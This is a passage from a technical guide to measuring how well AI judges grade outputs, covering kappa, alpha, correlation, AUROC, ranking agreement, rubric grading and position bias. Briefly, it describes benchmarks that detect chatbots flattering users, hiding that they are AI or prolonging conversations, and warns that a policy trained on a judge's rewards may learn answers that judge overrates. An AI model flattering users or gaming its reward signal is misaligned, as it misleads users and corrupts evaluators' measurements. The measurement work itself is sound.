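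Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of them, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. Because they drew each judge's recall and false alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, many simulated judges were worse than guessing, which real candidates seldom are. Balanced accuracy is still a good default for yes-or-no verdicts, but when two judges have similar scores, choosing between them also requires their recall on each class.

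### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa asks how much two raters agree beyond what their habits alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Suppose a judge and a person rate 100 episodes. Both answer "success" on 85 and both answer "failure" on 5. Only the judge answers "success" on another 5, and only the person does on the last 5. They agree on 90%. Since each answers "success" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If the person's labels are the reference, the judge's balanced accuracy is (85/90 + 5/10) / 2 = 0.72. A judge that always answered "success" would also agree with the person on 90%, but its kappa would be 0 and its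 balanced accuracy 0.50.

Kappa falls as one label becomes rarer, even if the judge remains just as good at recognising each class. A judge with 90% recall on both successes and failures has a kappa of 0.80 when half the items are failures, 0.59 when a tenth are, and 0.14 when one in a hundred is. Kappa can even be negative when raters agree on most items. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which deals with extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports an example from ratings of the form of summaries. The ratings were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than a point apart, but weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings fell into one category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports plain percentage agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures because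 almost every answer to some safety questions is "no".

Percentage agreement and kappa can be compared only if they are calculated on the same items. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human votes on MT-Bench 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. The gap was 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges, and they interpret it as the amount by which plain agreement overstates a judge's ability. But the percentage leaves out the items that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. With two equally common answers, 84.9% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70, so much of the remaining drop to 0.51 probably comes from the ties. Norman and colleagues attribute the size of the gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, but balanced labels reduce chance agreement, which narrows the gap.

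Researchers often describe kappa values in words, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. These terms are conventions that don't account for how hard the task is or how common each label is. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade AI agents' use of software tools, the two judges that agreed most, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same verdict 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 73% of the time by chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects ten studies whose kappas between judges and human experts range from 0.59 to 0.88. These kappas can't be used to rank the judges, because each study had its own task and mix of labels.

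Agreement between people is a better yardstick here too. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that look for nine kinds of harmful social behaviour in chatbots' replies, such as flattery or hiding that the chatbot is an AI. Pairs of people labelled 180 replies. Across all nine behaviours, they reached a kappa of 0.73 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.65 with them. The gap was wider on flattery, where people reached 0.76 with each other and the judge reached 0.44 with them. The figures for single behaviours are rough because each rests on 20 replies, but a gap this wide is a reason to collect more labels for flattery before relying on the judge to detect it.

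Kappa suits cases like this one, where the reference is other people's opinion. When the reference is a fact, such as whether current flows through a plug, the two recalls are easier to interpret, and Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant.

### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For larger panels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, whose general form appears in Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*:

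alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the collection, whichever items they belong to. For yes-or-no labels, the disagreement between two ratings is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For scores, it is usually the squared difference, so the disagreement between a 4 and a 5 is smaller than between a 1 and a 5.

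Suppose three people label four episodes. All three call the first a success, two call the second a success, and all three call the other two failures. They disagree only on the second episode, in two of its three pairs of ratings, so the observed disagreement averaged over the four episodes is (2/3) / 4 = 0.167. Of the 12 ratings, 5 are "success" and 7 are "failure", so two drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 5 × 7 / (12 × 11) = 0.530. Alpha is 1 − 0.167 / 0.530 = 0.69.

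*Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of judges that contradict themselves, explains that alpha also works when some ratings are missing. A common rule of thumb, repeated in *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), is that alpha should be at least 0.667 before researchers draw conclusions from the ratings and at least 0.80 before they call the ratings reliable.

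Alpha treats all raters as interchangeable, which makes it a poor test of a judge. If an AI judge joins a panel of three people, only three of the six pairs of raters include the judge, so strong agreement among the people can keep alpha high even when the judge agrees poorly with them. Computing alpha for the people alone and then comparing the judge with each person shows the judge's agreement more clearly.

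### Scores

For scores on a scale, the most common statistic is Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With x for the reference scores, y for the judge's scores and bars for averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks, so it needs only a consistent order, not a straight-line relationship. Neither correlation changes if the judge adds a constant to every score. Other statistics compare the scores directly. Exact match is the share of items with identical scores, mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, and mean squared error is the average squared difference, which gives large differences more weight.

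Suppose people have given four attempts the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three judges score the same attempts.

| Judge's scores | Pearson correlation | Exact match | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (always one too high) | 1.00 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2 (one bad miss) | 0.63 | 75% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 (always the same) | undefined | 25% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

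The judge that always scores one point too high has a perfect correlation but no exact matches. It ranks the attempts perfectly, but a developer who kept every attempt it scored 4 or higher would keep one that deserved a 3. Its mean absolute error is no better than that of the judge that gives everything a 3, whose scores carry no information. This problem is common when most items score about the same, because a constant answer then has a small average error.

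*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-step test to address this weakness of correlation. Fifty-four models and three experts scored the same 1,994 answers to questions as wrong, partly right or right. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Nine of those failed the second step, which required a model's kappa with the experts to be close to or above the experts' kappa with one another, about 0.80, so 27 models passed both. The choice of measure made little difference among the top models, since the same five had the highest correlations and the highest kappas.

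A single correlation can also conceal where a judge goes wrong, as *Beyond correlation* (2024) warns. If a test set mixes easy tasks, on which most attempts succeed, with hard ones on which most fail, a judge can earn a high correlation by recognising the task. It may still be unable to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so the correlation should also be computed within each task. (Tests of robot progress scores often use value-order correlation, which compares a judge's scores for the frames of a video with the order in which the frames occurred.)

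### Order and probability

Some uses need only the order of the attempts. Pairwise ordering accuracy is the share of pairs with different reference scores in which the judge puts the better attempt ahead, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.50. In the table, the judge with one bad miss orders four of the six pairs correctly, ties one and reverses one, which gives 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Kendall's tau also measures ordering, on a scale from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

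The same idea applies to a judge that returns a probability of success. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a judge gives three successes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two failures 0.7 and 0.3. Five of the six success-failure pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a cutoff of 0.5, the judge correctly classifies two of the three successes and one of the two failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.58.

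If the judge halved all five probabilities, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but every attempt would fall below the 0.5 cutoff and balanced accuracy would drop to 0.50. A high AUROC therefore means that a good cutoff may exist, but it may not be 0.5. The cutoff should come from labelled items outside the test set.

Sometimes the judge's probabilities themselves must be accurate, which AUROC doesn't test. Suppose a retry takes a robot 10 seconds and always works, while continuing after a failed step wastes 60 seconds. If p is the probability that the step succeeded, continuing wastes 60 × (1 − p) seconds on average, so the robot should retry whenever p is below 5/6, or about 0.83. The robot can use the judge's probability as p only if the judge is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the steps to which it gives a probability of 0.8 succeeded.

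### When failures are rare

Precision, the share of a judge's flags that are right, depends heavily on how common the flagged outcome is. Suppose a robot fails in 0.1% of its episodes, and a judge flags 95% of failures but also 2% of successes. In 100,000 episodes, the judge flags 95 of the 100 failures and 1,998 of the 99,900 successes, so only about 4.5% of its 2,093 flags are right, yet its balanced accuracy is 0.965. If 1% of the episodes were failures, 32% of the flags would be right, and if 50% were failures, 98% would be right.

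In general,

precision of flags = recall × f / (recall × f + false alarm rate × (1 − f)),

where f is the share of failures among the episodes the judge will actually see. A precision measured on a balanced test set therefore says little about a system that rarely fails. The evaluator should measure recall and the false alarm rate and then put the expected f into the formula.

Even this can be misleading if the test set has few successes. A judge that raises no false alarms on 300 successes could still have a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, if 0.1% of cases are failures and the judge catches 95% of them, fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct.

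Rare successes cause the same problem when a judge filters training data. If a policy succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and a judge passes 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, only 53% of the attempts it keeps are successes (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16)).

### Agreement on items and agreement on rankings

A judge that often errs on single items can still rank systems correctly, because errors that fall evenly on all systems tend to cancel out. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 60% of comparisons, and a judge matches their preference 70% of the time, whichever system they prefer. X then wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the judge's verdicts and, with enough comparisons, ranks first. Another judge might match people 60% of the time when they prefer X and 85% of the time when they prefer Y. It also agrees with 70% of the human preferences overall (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85), but X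 wins only 42% of its verdicts, so it tends to rank Y first, and more comparisons would make that wrong ranking look more certain.

In two recent studies, AI judges gave different scores but ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each check the replies of 26 chatbots for rule violations, with one chatbot tested in three additional configurations. Agreement between pairs of judges on single replies ranged from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.72, yet their rankings of the 29 entries had Spearman correlations of at least 0.96. The violation rates differed much more between judges than the rankings did. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 28.5% of checks according to Claude Opus 4.6 and in 41.2% according to GPT-5.4. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, likewise found that changing the judge shifted the scores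 of 12 systems but preserved their order.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Visitors had already voted on each comparison. Han and Kim had predicted beforehand that the median Kendall's tau between the judges' rankings and the human ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs of systems in the human order, out of 36 |
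|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 |

The kappas understate how well the judges agree with the human voters. The judges returned a tie in 12% to 22% of comparisons, and every tie counted as a disagreement because the human votes included none. A single visitor's vote is also a noisy reference. But noise doesn't explain GPT-6 Luna's ranking of the systems. Of the 23 pairs of systems where the human votes showed a clear winner, Luna also reached a statistically clear conclusion on 14, and on 7 of those it preferred the other system. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the human voters did, and an error that favours some systems over others doesn't cancel out across comparisons.

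The two studies also measured different kinds of agreement. Huang and colleagues compared three judges with one another, so their rank correlations would not show an error that all three shared, whereas Han and Kim compared their results with human votes. Huang and colleagues had about 3,100 checks per system and violation rates from 14% to 68%, which makes a ranking easy to reproduce. Han and Kim had about 120 comparisons for each pair of systems.

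Judges can share an error that reverses a ranking. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search engines, AI judges placed every ranking method based on a language model above "oracle" rankings, although human assessors had scored the oracle rankings higher. Item-level figures cannot replace a check of the ranking itself. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that the order of candidate judges differed substantially between tests on single items and tests of how they ranked systems. But a ranking of nine systems is a small sample. Han and Kim calculate that purely random errors could have produced any of the five tau values, so tau should accompany a comparison of the judge's error rates on each system.

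### Which statistic for which use

A judge can be excellent for one purpose and poor for another. The judge in the kappa example had 5 false positives and 5 false negatives, which cancelled out, so the 90% success rate it reported was exactly right. But it missed half of the failures, so it would be bad at filtering them out. If it identified the same shares of successes and failures correctly on a policy that succeeds half the time, it would report a success rate of 72%.

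Guerdan and colleagues distinguish between using verdicts to filter items, which requires the right decision on each one, and using them to estimate a rate, where only the difference between false positives and false negatives matters. They also prove that unless two measures always rise and fall together, there are cases in which selecting a judge by one gives a different result from selecting by the other. The choice of measure therefore has to depend on how the verdicts will be used.

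| Use of the verdict | Main statistic | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two systems' success rates | Balanced accuracy, computed for each system | Both recalls for each system |
| Rank many systems | Kendall's tau with the reference ranking | Number of systems, and error rates for each |
| State one system's success rate | Judge's rate minus the reference rate | Both recalls, which allow a correction |
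| Filter training data | Precision of "success" verdicts at the expected success rate | Recall on successes |
| Reward a policy with yes-or-no verdicts | Recall on failures, especially near misses | Recall on successes |
| Reward a policy with graded scores | Pairwise ordering accuracy within each task | Mean absolute error, especially on failures |
| Decide whether to retry | Average cost of the judge's errors at the chosen cutoff | Calibration and AUROC |
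| Flag rare failures for people to check | Precision of flags at the expected failure rate | Recall on failures |
| Use scores at face value | Mean absolute error | Exact match and correlation |
| Replace a human rater where no fact settles the matter | Kappa with people, next to kappa between people | Percentage agreement and the full table of counts |

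## How accurately judges grade written answers

Judges are most accurate when the prompt contains the correct answer and they only have to compare the response with it. They are less accurate when a correct answer exists but they have to work it out themselves. When the verdict depends on norms or taste, there may be no correct verdict, so agreement with people has to be measured instead of accuracy.

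### With a reference answer

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents remember what happened during long tasks, such as browsing websites or repairing software. Graduate-level annotators wrote the questions and reference answers, and a second annotator reviewed them. The judge, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and replies "yes" or "no".

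To validate the judge, Zhao and colleagues sampled 300 answers by GPT-5.2, 50 from each of six kinds of task. At least two people labelled each answer from the same three texts, and a third settled disagreements.

| | Judge answers "yes" | Judge answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 190 | 15 |
| People: incorrect | 7 | 88 |

The judge's grades match the human grades on 278 of the 300 answers, or 92.7%. A judge that always answered "yes" would have matched 68.3%. The judge correctly grades 92.7% of the correct answers and 92.6% of the incorrect ones, so its balanced accuracy is also 0.93. Its kappa is 0.83. Many benchmark papers validate their judge this way, reporting its accuracy on a few hundred labelled items in the appendix.

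This result is good but narrow. The people and the judge used the same reference answers, so the test measures how well the judge compares two texts but can't detect errors in the references. All 300 answers also came from one strong model, whereas the benchmark uses the judge to compare memory systems that mostly answer far fewer questions correctly. At the same error rates, the judge would give a system that is right 20% of the time a score of 24%, but those rates may change if weaker systems give vaguer answers.

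Zhao and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B with four other judges on this sample. Agreement ranged from 92.8% with GPT-5.4 down to 84.7% with DeepSeek V3.2. They take this as reassurance that the choice of judge doesn't affect how the systems rank, but the lowest figure is less reassuring because it leaves DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy uncertain. Qwen3-32B was wrong on 7.3% of the answers and differed from DeepSeek V3.2 on 15.3%. When two judges differ on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so DeepSeek V3.2 must have been wrong on at least 8%. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 77% to 92%.

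### With a correct answer that the judge doesn't have

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on 350 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The questions are hard ones from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and coding contests, and a program can check the answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. They also removed answers that the program had rejected only because of their formatting. Because one model wrote both answers in a pair, they are similar in style, and the judge must rely mainly on the content.

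A judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order. It gets credit if it prefers the right answer both times, or if it prefers the right answer once and calls a tie the other time. Under this rule, a judge that picks at random each time scores 25% on average, and one that always prefers the answer shown first scores 0%. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the baseline for guessing, but that applies only to a judge that picks an answer at random and keeps it when the order changes.

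The 2024 results were poor. GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% when told to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before replying, reached 75%, and o3-mini, which the researchers added later, reached 81%. Most models fine-tuned as judges scored below 41%. *JudgePanel* (2026) still finds that specialised judges don't consistently beat general models on JudgeBench and three similar tests, although its own compact judge outperforms the others it tested.

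By spring 2026, the best general models scored close to the maximum. Norman and colleagues report 96% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 81% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off.

Norman and colleagues asked for only one verdict per pair, which is easier than having to be right with the answers in both orders. GPT-4o scored 67% in their test, so perhaps ten points or more of the apparent progress since 2024 come from the different procedure. Under identical conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored about 30 points higher than GPT-4o. Some of this gain may come from newer models having trained on JudgeBench, which has been public since October 2024.

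RewardBench 2 is harder in one respect, because the judge must pick the best of four answers and guessing is right only 25% of the time. On 100 of its prompts, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 75% for GPT-6 (95% interval 66% to 83%) and 73% for JEV, a judge designed for a system that accepts confident verdicts and passes on uncertain ones. This was not the official evaluation.

Four-way scores also look worse than scores on pairs. A judge that picks the right answer in 75% of four-way choices might pick it in 92% of pairs, if only one of the three wrong answers beats the right one on each prompt the judge fails. Norman and colleagues' 21 judges scored between 83% and 96% on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs.

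### When the judge can't solve the problem

Tan and colleagues also had several models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. The table shows the percentage of questions each model solved and the percentage of answer pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | All: solved | All: judged | Maths: solved | Maths: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55 | 57 | 59 | 75 | 74 | 60 |
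| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65 | 64 | 61 | 66 | 88 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 47 | 38 | 64 | 64 | 26 |

Overall, the models were about as good at judging answers as at solving the questions themselves. In mathematics, judging was easier than solving, presumably because a faulty step is easier to notice than to avoid. In coding, judging was harder, and a model that can write a working program may still overlook the one input on which someone else's program fails. These two categories contain only 56 and 42 questions, but the differences are large.

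Judging isn't much easier overall than answering the questions, even though a judge only has to choose between two answers. One likely reason is that the judge works out its own solution and picks the answer that matches it. If its solution contains the same mistake as the wrong answer, the judge prefers the wrong answer whichever order the two appear in. Its score then drops to roughly the share of questions it can solve. Asking the judge again won't expose this kind of error, because it will probably repeat the mistake.

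A further test supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs, using answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o. Both models judged the new pairs less accurately, but the drop was much larger for Claude, whose own mistakes the pairs contained. Its score fell from 64% on the GPT-4o pairs to 45% on the new ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 57% to 54%.

The 2026 JudgeBench scores come from questions that GPT-4o could solve some of the time, and the best current models can probably solve most of them. A score of 96% therefore shows that these models can grade a weaker model's answers to problems they can solve themselves, but not how well they grade answers to problems they would get wrong, as they must when a developer uses them to judge their equals or successors. Testing that requires new answer pairs built from a current model's mistakes, which the JudgeBench method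 can produce from any set of questions whose answers can be checked automatically.

A judge that is given a reference answer largely doesn't need to solve the problem itself. In AMA-Bench, Qwen3-32B could grade the much stronger GPT-5.2 because it had reference answers to compare with GPT-5.2's. Even a reference the judge wrote itself can help, as it did for GPT-4 on the ten mathematics questions described earlier, but such a reference can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

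### Steps and checklists

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer by an invalid method. A judge that checks only the final answer will accept this work, but someone grading a mathematical proof has to reject an invalid method, because a proof consists of its steps.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, treats recognising a correct final answer and finding a faulty step as separate abilities. JudgeBench mainly measures the first, so a judge's result on it is weak evidence that the judge can grade proofs. ProcessBench and PRMBench measure the second by asking a model to identify the errors in a worked mathematical solution. The survey recommends reporting a score for individual steps alongside the score for final answers.

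When the quality of an answer depends on several things, developers often grade it with a checklist, also called a rubric. Choi, Son and colleagues, in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), use checklists for 653 questions that Korean internet users had asked about their own photographs. One user asked about a worm-like creature in a picture from the sea off Jeju Island. The checklist for that question covers whether the answer gives the animal's exact name and whether it makes clear that the animal is a snail and not a worm.

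OpenAI's o4-mini drafted these checklists from answers that the online community had accepted or found useful, and seven native Korean speakers reviewed and corrected them. The judge, GPT-5 Mini, gives an answer 1 point for each criterion it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it doesn't meet. The judge must also copy a line from the answer as evidence. An answer has 3.3 criteria on average, and its score is the mean of its points on them.

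With such a checklist, the judge doesn't need to know anything about snails, because the checklist already contains the expertise. The task is then similar to grading with a reference answer and has the same weakness. A good answer that the checklist doesn't cover loses points even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

Errors on single criteria also add up. If a judge is right on 90% of criteria and its errors are independent, it grades all the criteria in a list of five correctly only 59% of the time. An average over hundreds of answers can still be accurate if the judge is too strict as often as it is too lenient.

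### When the criterion is a norm

Some criteria don't have a factual answer but are clear enough for people to apply consistently. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether chatbots refuse to help with scientific misconduct, such as making up data. The judge decides whether a reply refuses or complies. A reply counts as compliance if it gives any useful guidance on the misconduct or makes excuses for it.

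Three people labelled 1,000 of the replies, and their kappas with one another were between 0.85 and 0.89. GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.86 with their consensus, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.87. The researchers chose GPT-5.5 as their main judge because it returned a usable verdict on 99.5% of the replies, compared with 95.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Missing verdicts matter if the replies without them are unusual, for instance because they contain the most objectionable material.

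Agreement was lower in EUDAIMONIA, the test of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, because its criteria leave more to interpretation. In an initial study, six people working in pairs labelled 90 replies. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, and the people agreed with their partners 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a gap of several points, since the margin of error on the 88.9% is about 6.5 points.

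The table gives the percentage agreement separately for four of the nine behaviours, based on the 180 replies in their later study.

| Behaviour | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and people | GPT-5.4 and people | Gemini 3.1 Pro and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a personal life | 95 | 98 | 93 | 88 |
| Imitating human speech | 75 | 83 | 63 | 83 |
| Prolonging the conversation | 95 | 83 | 58 | 78 |
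| Flattery | 90 | 70 | 65 | 65 |

All three judges detect a chatbot's claims to have a body or a hobby nearly as reliably as people do, because those claims are stated in the text. Flattery is harder to detect because the judge has to decide whether the user's message deserves the praise.

GPT-5.4's low figure for prolonging the conversation is partly due to its stricter reading of the criterion. Across the whole benchmark, it found this behaviour in 79% of the replies tested for it, while Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 49%. Huang and colleagues had revised the wording of the criteria until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, so the same wording may not work as well for another judge. Anyone who changes the judge should therefore compare the new judge's verdicts with people's.

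### When the criterion is taste

Agreement falls further when judges are asked only which of two answers is better. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared about 50,000 pairs of answers from 17 public data sets. Most of the data sets label the better answer according to the preferences of people or AI models, and the others use a benchmark's own criteria. On the quarter of the pairs that the researchers held back for testing, the judges matched the label 66.5% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%.

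To find out why judges differ, Cao and colleagues also asked them to compare the answers in each pair on 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and correctness. In one pair, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated plan A more insightful. The judges apparently detected the same differences but weighted them differently.

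Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on 86% of the individual qualities. This figure somewhat overstates their agreement because it excludes every comparison in which a judge's judgment changed when the order of the answers changed. Agreement was also much lower on some of the qualities that most influenced the overall verdict. Judges that preferred different answers agreed 92% of the time on which answer was more harmful but only 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate, so some disagreements that look like differences in taste are about facts.

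Where the difference really is one of weight, a developer can adjust it without retraining the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on the 87 qualities and used a statistical model to learn how much each quality should count:

probability that A is preferred = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Here d is the judge's verdict on a quality, w is the weight of that quality, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. With weights fitted separately to each data set's labels, average agreement rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The gain falls to 4.0 points without one data set that has unusually obvious differences in style.

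With just 256 labels per data set, four judges gained between 1.7 and 4.1 points. But no single set of weights would suit everyone, because the preferred answers tended to be wordier in one data set and less wordy in another.

### Whether it is enough to match another person

Researchers often consider an AI judge good enough once it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. They reason that anyone who would accept one person's label can also accept the judge's. This reasoning is sound if people's opinions are the standard, the judge replaces a single person, and its disagreements with the majority are no more systematic than that person's.

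The last condition often fails because one AI judge usually replaces many people. Suppose 50 people grade 20 answers each, and one of them dislikes informal writing. That affects 20 of the 1,000 grades. If an AI judge has the same dislike, it affects all 1,000, and a chatbot with an informal style will rank too low no matter how many answers the judge grades. This can happen even if the judge agrees with a typical person exactly as often as that one grader does.

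The figures for judge-human and human-human agreement must also measure the same thing. Meguimtsop and colleagues compare each judge with the consensus of three people, but they compare the people with one another individually, which favours the judge, as in the SummEval comparison. When a judge is compared with one person at a time, kappa ranges from 0.80 to 0.92, which still overlaps with the range between people. The conclusion that the judges are about as good as another annotator therefore seems right in this case.

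Agreement with people is least informative about a judge's accuracy when a question has a correct answer that people tend to miss. Tan and colleagues argue that on hard problems, people who grade under time pressure may favour the answer that sounds more plausible or is longer. If 20 of 100 mathematical solutions contain an error that nearly everyone overlooks, a judge that overlooks the same errors will agree with people on all 100 but grade only 80 correctly. A judge that catches every error will grade all 100 correctly but agree with people on only 80, so selecting a judge by its agreement with people would favour the less accurate one.

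AI judges can also make the same errors as each other, so a second judge isn't necessarily an independent check. The three judges in EUDAIMONIA agreed with each other at kappas of 0.68 to 0.82 across the whole benchmark, but on flattery they agreed with people at only 0.33 to 0.44. A majority vote of the three would probably have repeated their shared error.

The problem is worse if the same judge, or a closely related model, also supplied the rewards in training. The system may have learned to produce the answers that this family of judges overrates, and the final evaluation will then count them as progress. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* recommends basing the final evaluation on an unrelated judge, a set of items labelled by people, or a measure that a program can verify.

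Errors that people and AI judges share show up only on items whose correct answer doesn't depend on the opinion of either. For mathematics and code, a program can often supply that answer. For essays and reports, a test builder can take sound texts, insert errors such as a wrong date or a conclusion that doesn't follow, and count how many the judge and the people each find. If both miss the same errors, high agreement between them is no reason to trust either.

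## Testing a judge for bias and instability

A judge's verdict shouldn't depend on anything unrelated to quality. To test this, an evaluator changes one irrelevant thing, such as the order of two answers, and counts how often the verdict changes. When it does, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the test doesn't need reference labels. But a verdict that stays the same can still be wrong. Tests for self-preference and for errors that judges share do need labels.

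### Swapping the two answers

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. To measure it, the evaluator runs the judge on each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If the judge picks the same position both times, such as the first, it has reversed its preference between the two answers.

In Norman and colleagues' spring 2026 tests, the median judge reversed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o mini's reversal rate was 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, reversed less often there than on MT-Bench.

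Reversals are more common when the answers are similar and the judge can't declare a tie. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, with each summary about a tenth as long as its article. The reversal rate ranged from 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

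The slot a judge favours can depend on the prompt layout and the task. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout that Zarei and colleagues tried, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 picked each slot about half the time, within 4 percentage points. On SummEval, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs on which the same model's verdict depended on the order. In both orders, the model chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs and whichever came first on one. A swap test therefore has to use the prompt and the kind of output that the judge will be used with.

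A judge may reverse its verdict when two answers swap places simply because its choices are noisy. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows how to tell when noise alone can't explain the reversal rate. If a judge picks answer X with probability p in either order, and its two verdicts are independent, it reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. If it ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q, it reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%. The judge Gemma reversed on 78.8% of pairs, the rate expected from a judge that ignores the content and picks the first slot 88% of the time.

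A rate below 50% could come from noise or position bias, so the evaluator also needs to rerun the pairs in the same order. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, ran this test on qwen3.5. The model reversed its verdict on 60.9% of swapped pairs but on only 10.5% of identical reruns.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, count a win only if both verdicts name the same answer, and otherwise record a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with five judges from 2024 and 2025. Agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

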